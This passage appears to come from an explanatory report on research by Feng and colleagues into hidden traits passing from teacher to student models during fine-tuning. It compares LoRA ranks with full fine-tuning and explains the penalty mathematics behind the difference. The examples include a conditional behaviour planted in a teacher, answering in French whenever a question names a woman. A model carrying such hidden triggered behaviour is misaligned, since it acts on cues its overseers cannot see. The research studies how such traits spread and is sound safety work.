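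Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most, so these experiments show how strong transfer can get rather than its usual strength. When they instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on unseen lists, low-rank students still picked up a preference for cats or dolphins, but students of every rank picked up little preference for owls or dogs.

### Does the result extend to full fine-tuning?

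In full fine-tuning, the L2 penalty directly penalised distance from the pretrained weights, as L2-SP does. It raised transfer only from 14% to 21%, an effect Feng and colleagues call slight. Picking the best of several penalty strengths would produce some increase by chance alone, so there is little evidence that L2-SP amplifies hidden traits when all the weights are trained.

The mathematics of the two penalties gives a reason for the difference. Many pairs of LoRA matrices A and B produce the same update. Among these pairs, the smallest value of the penalty ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of the update's singular values, Σσᵢ, which measure its strength in each direction. L2-SP penalises the sum of their squares, Σσᵢ². An update with a single singular value of 1 and an update with four singular values of 0.5 both have a length of 1, so L2-SP penalises them equally, but the LoRA penalty is twice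 as large for the second. The LoRA penalty therefore pushes the update into a few directions as well as keeping it short.

The measured updates fit this explanation. In the Catholicism test, the penalty reduced the effective number of directions in the rank-256 update from 9.0 to 1.1. In full fine-tuning, the number barely changed, from about 1,010 without a penalty to 1,025 with one. Concentrating the update in a few directions may therefore matter more for hidden traits than keeping it small.

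Even with LoRA, the effect depends on the trait. Feng and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a question contained a female name. Students picked up this habit most readily at ranks 3 to 8, less at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all with full fine-tuning. The habit needed about three directions, while a preference for an animal seems to need only one or two. Restricting fine-tuning to fewer directions than a trait needs would weaken the trait's transfer, but it would also prevent the model from learning any useful skill that needs as many.
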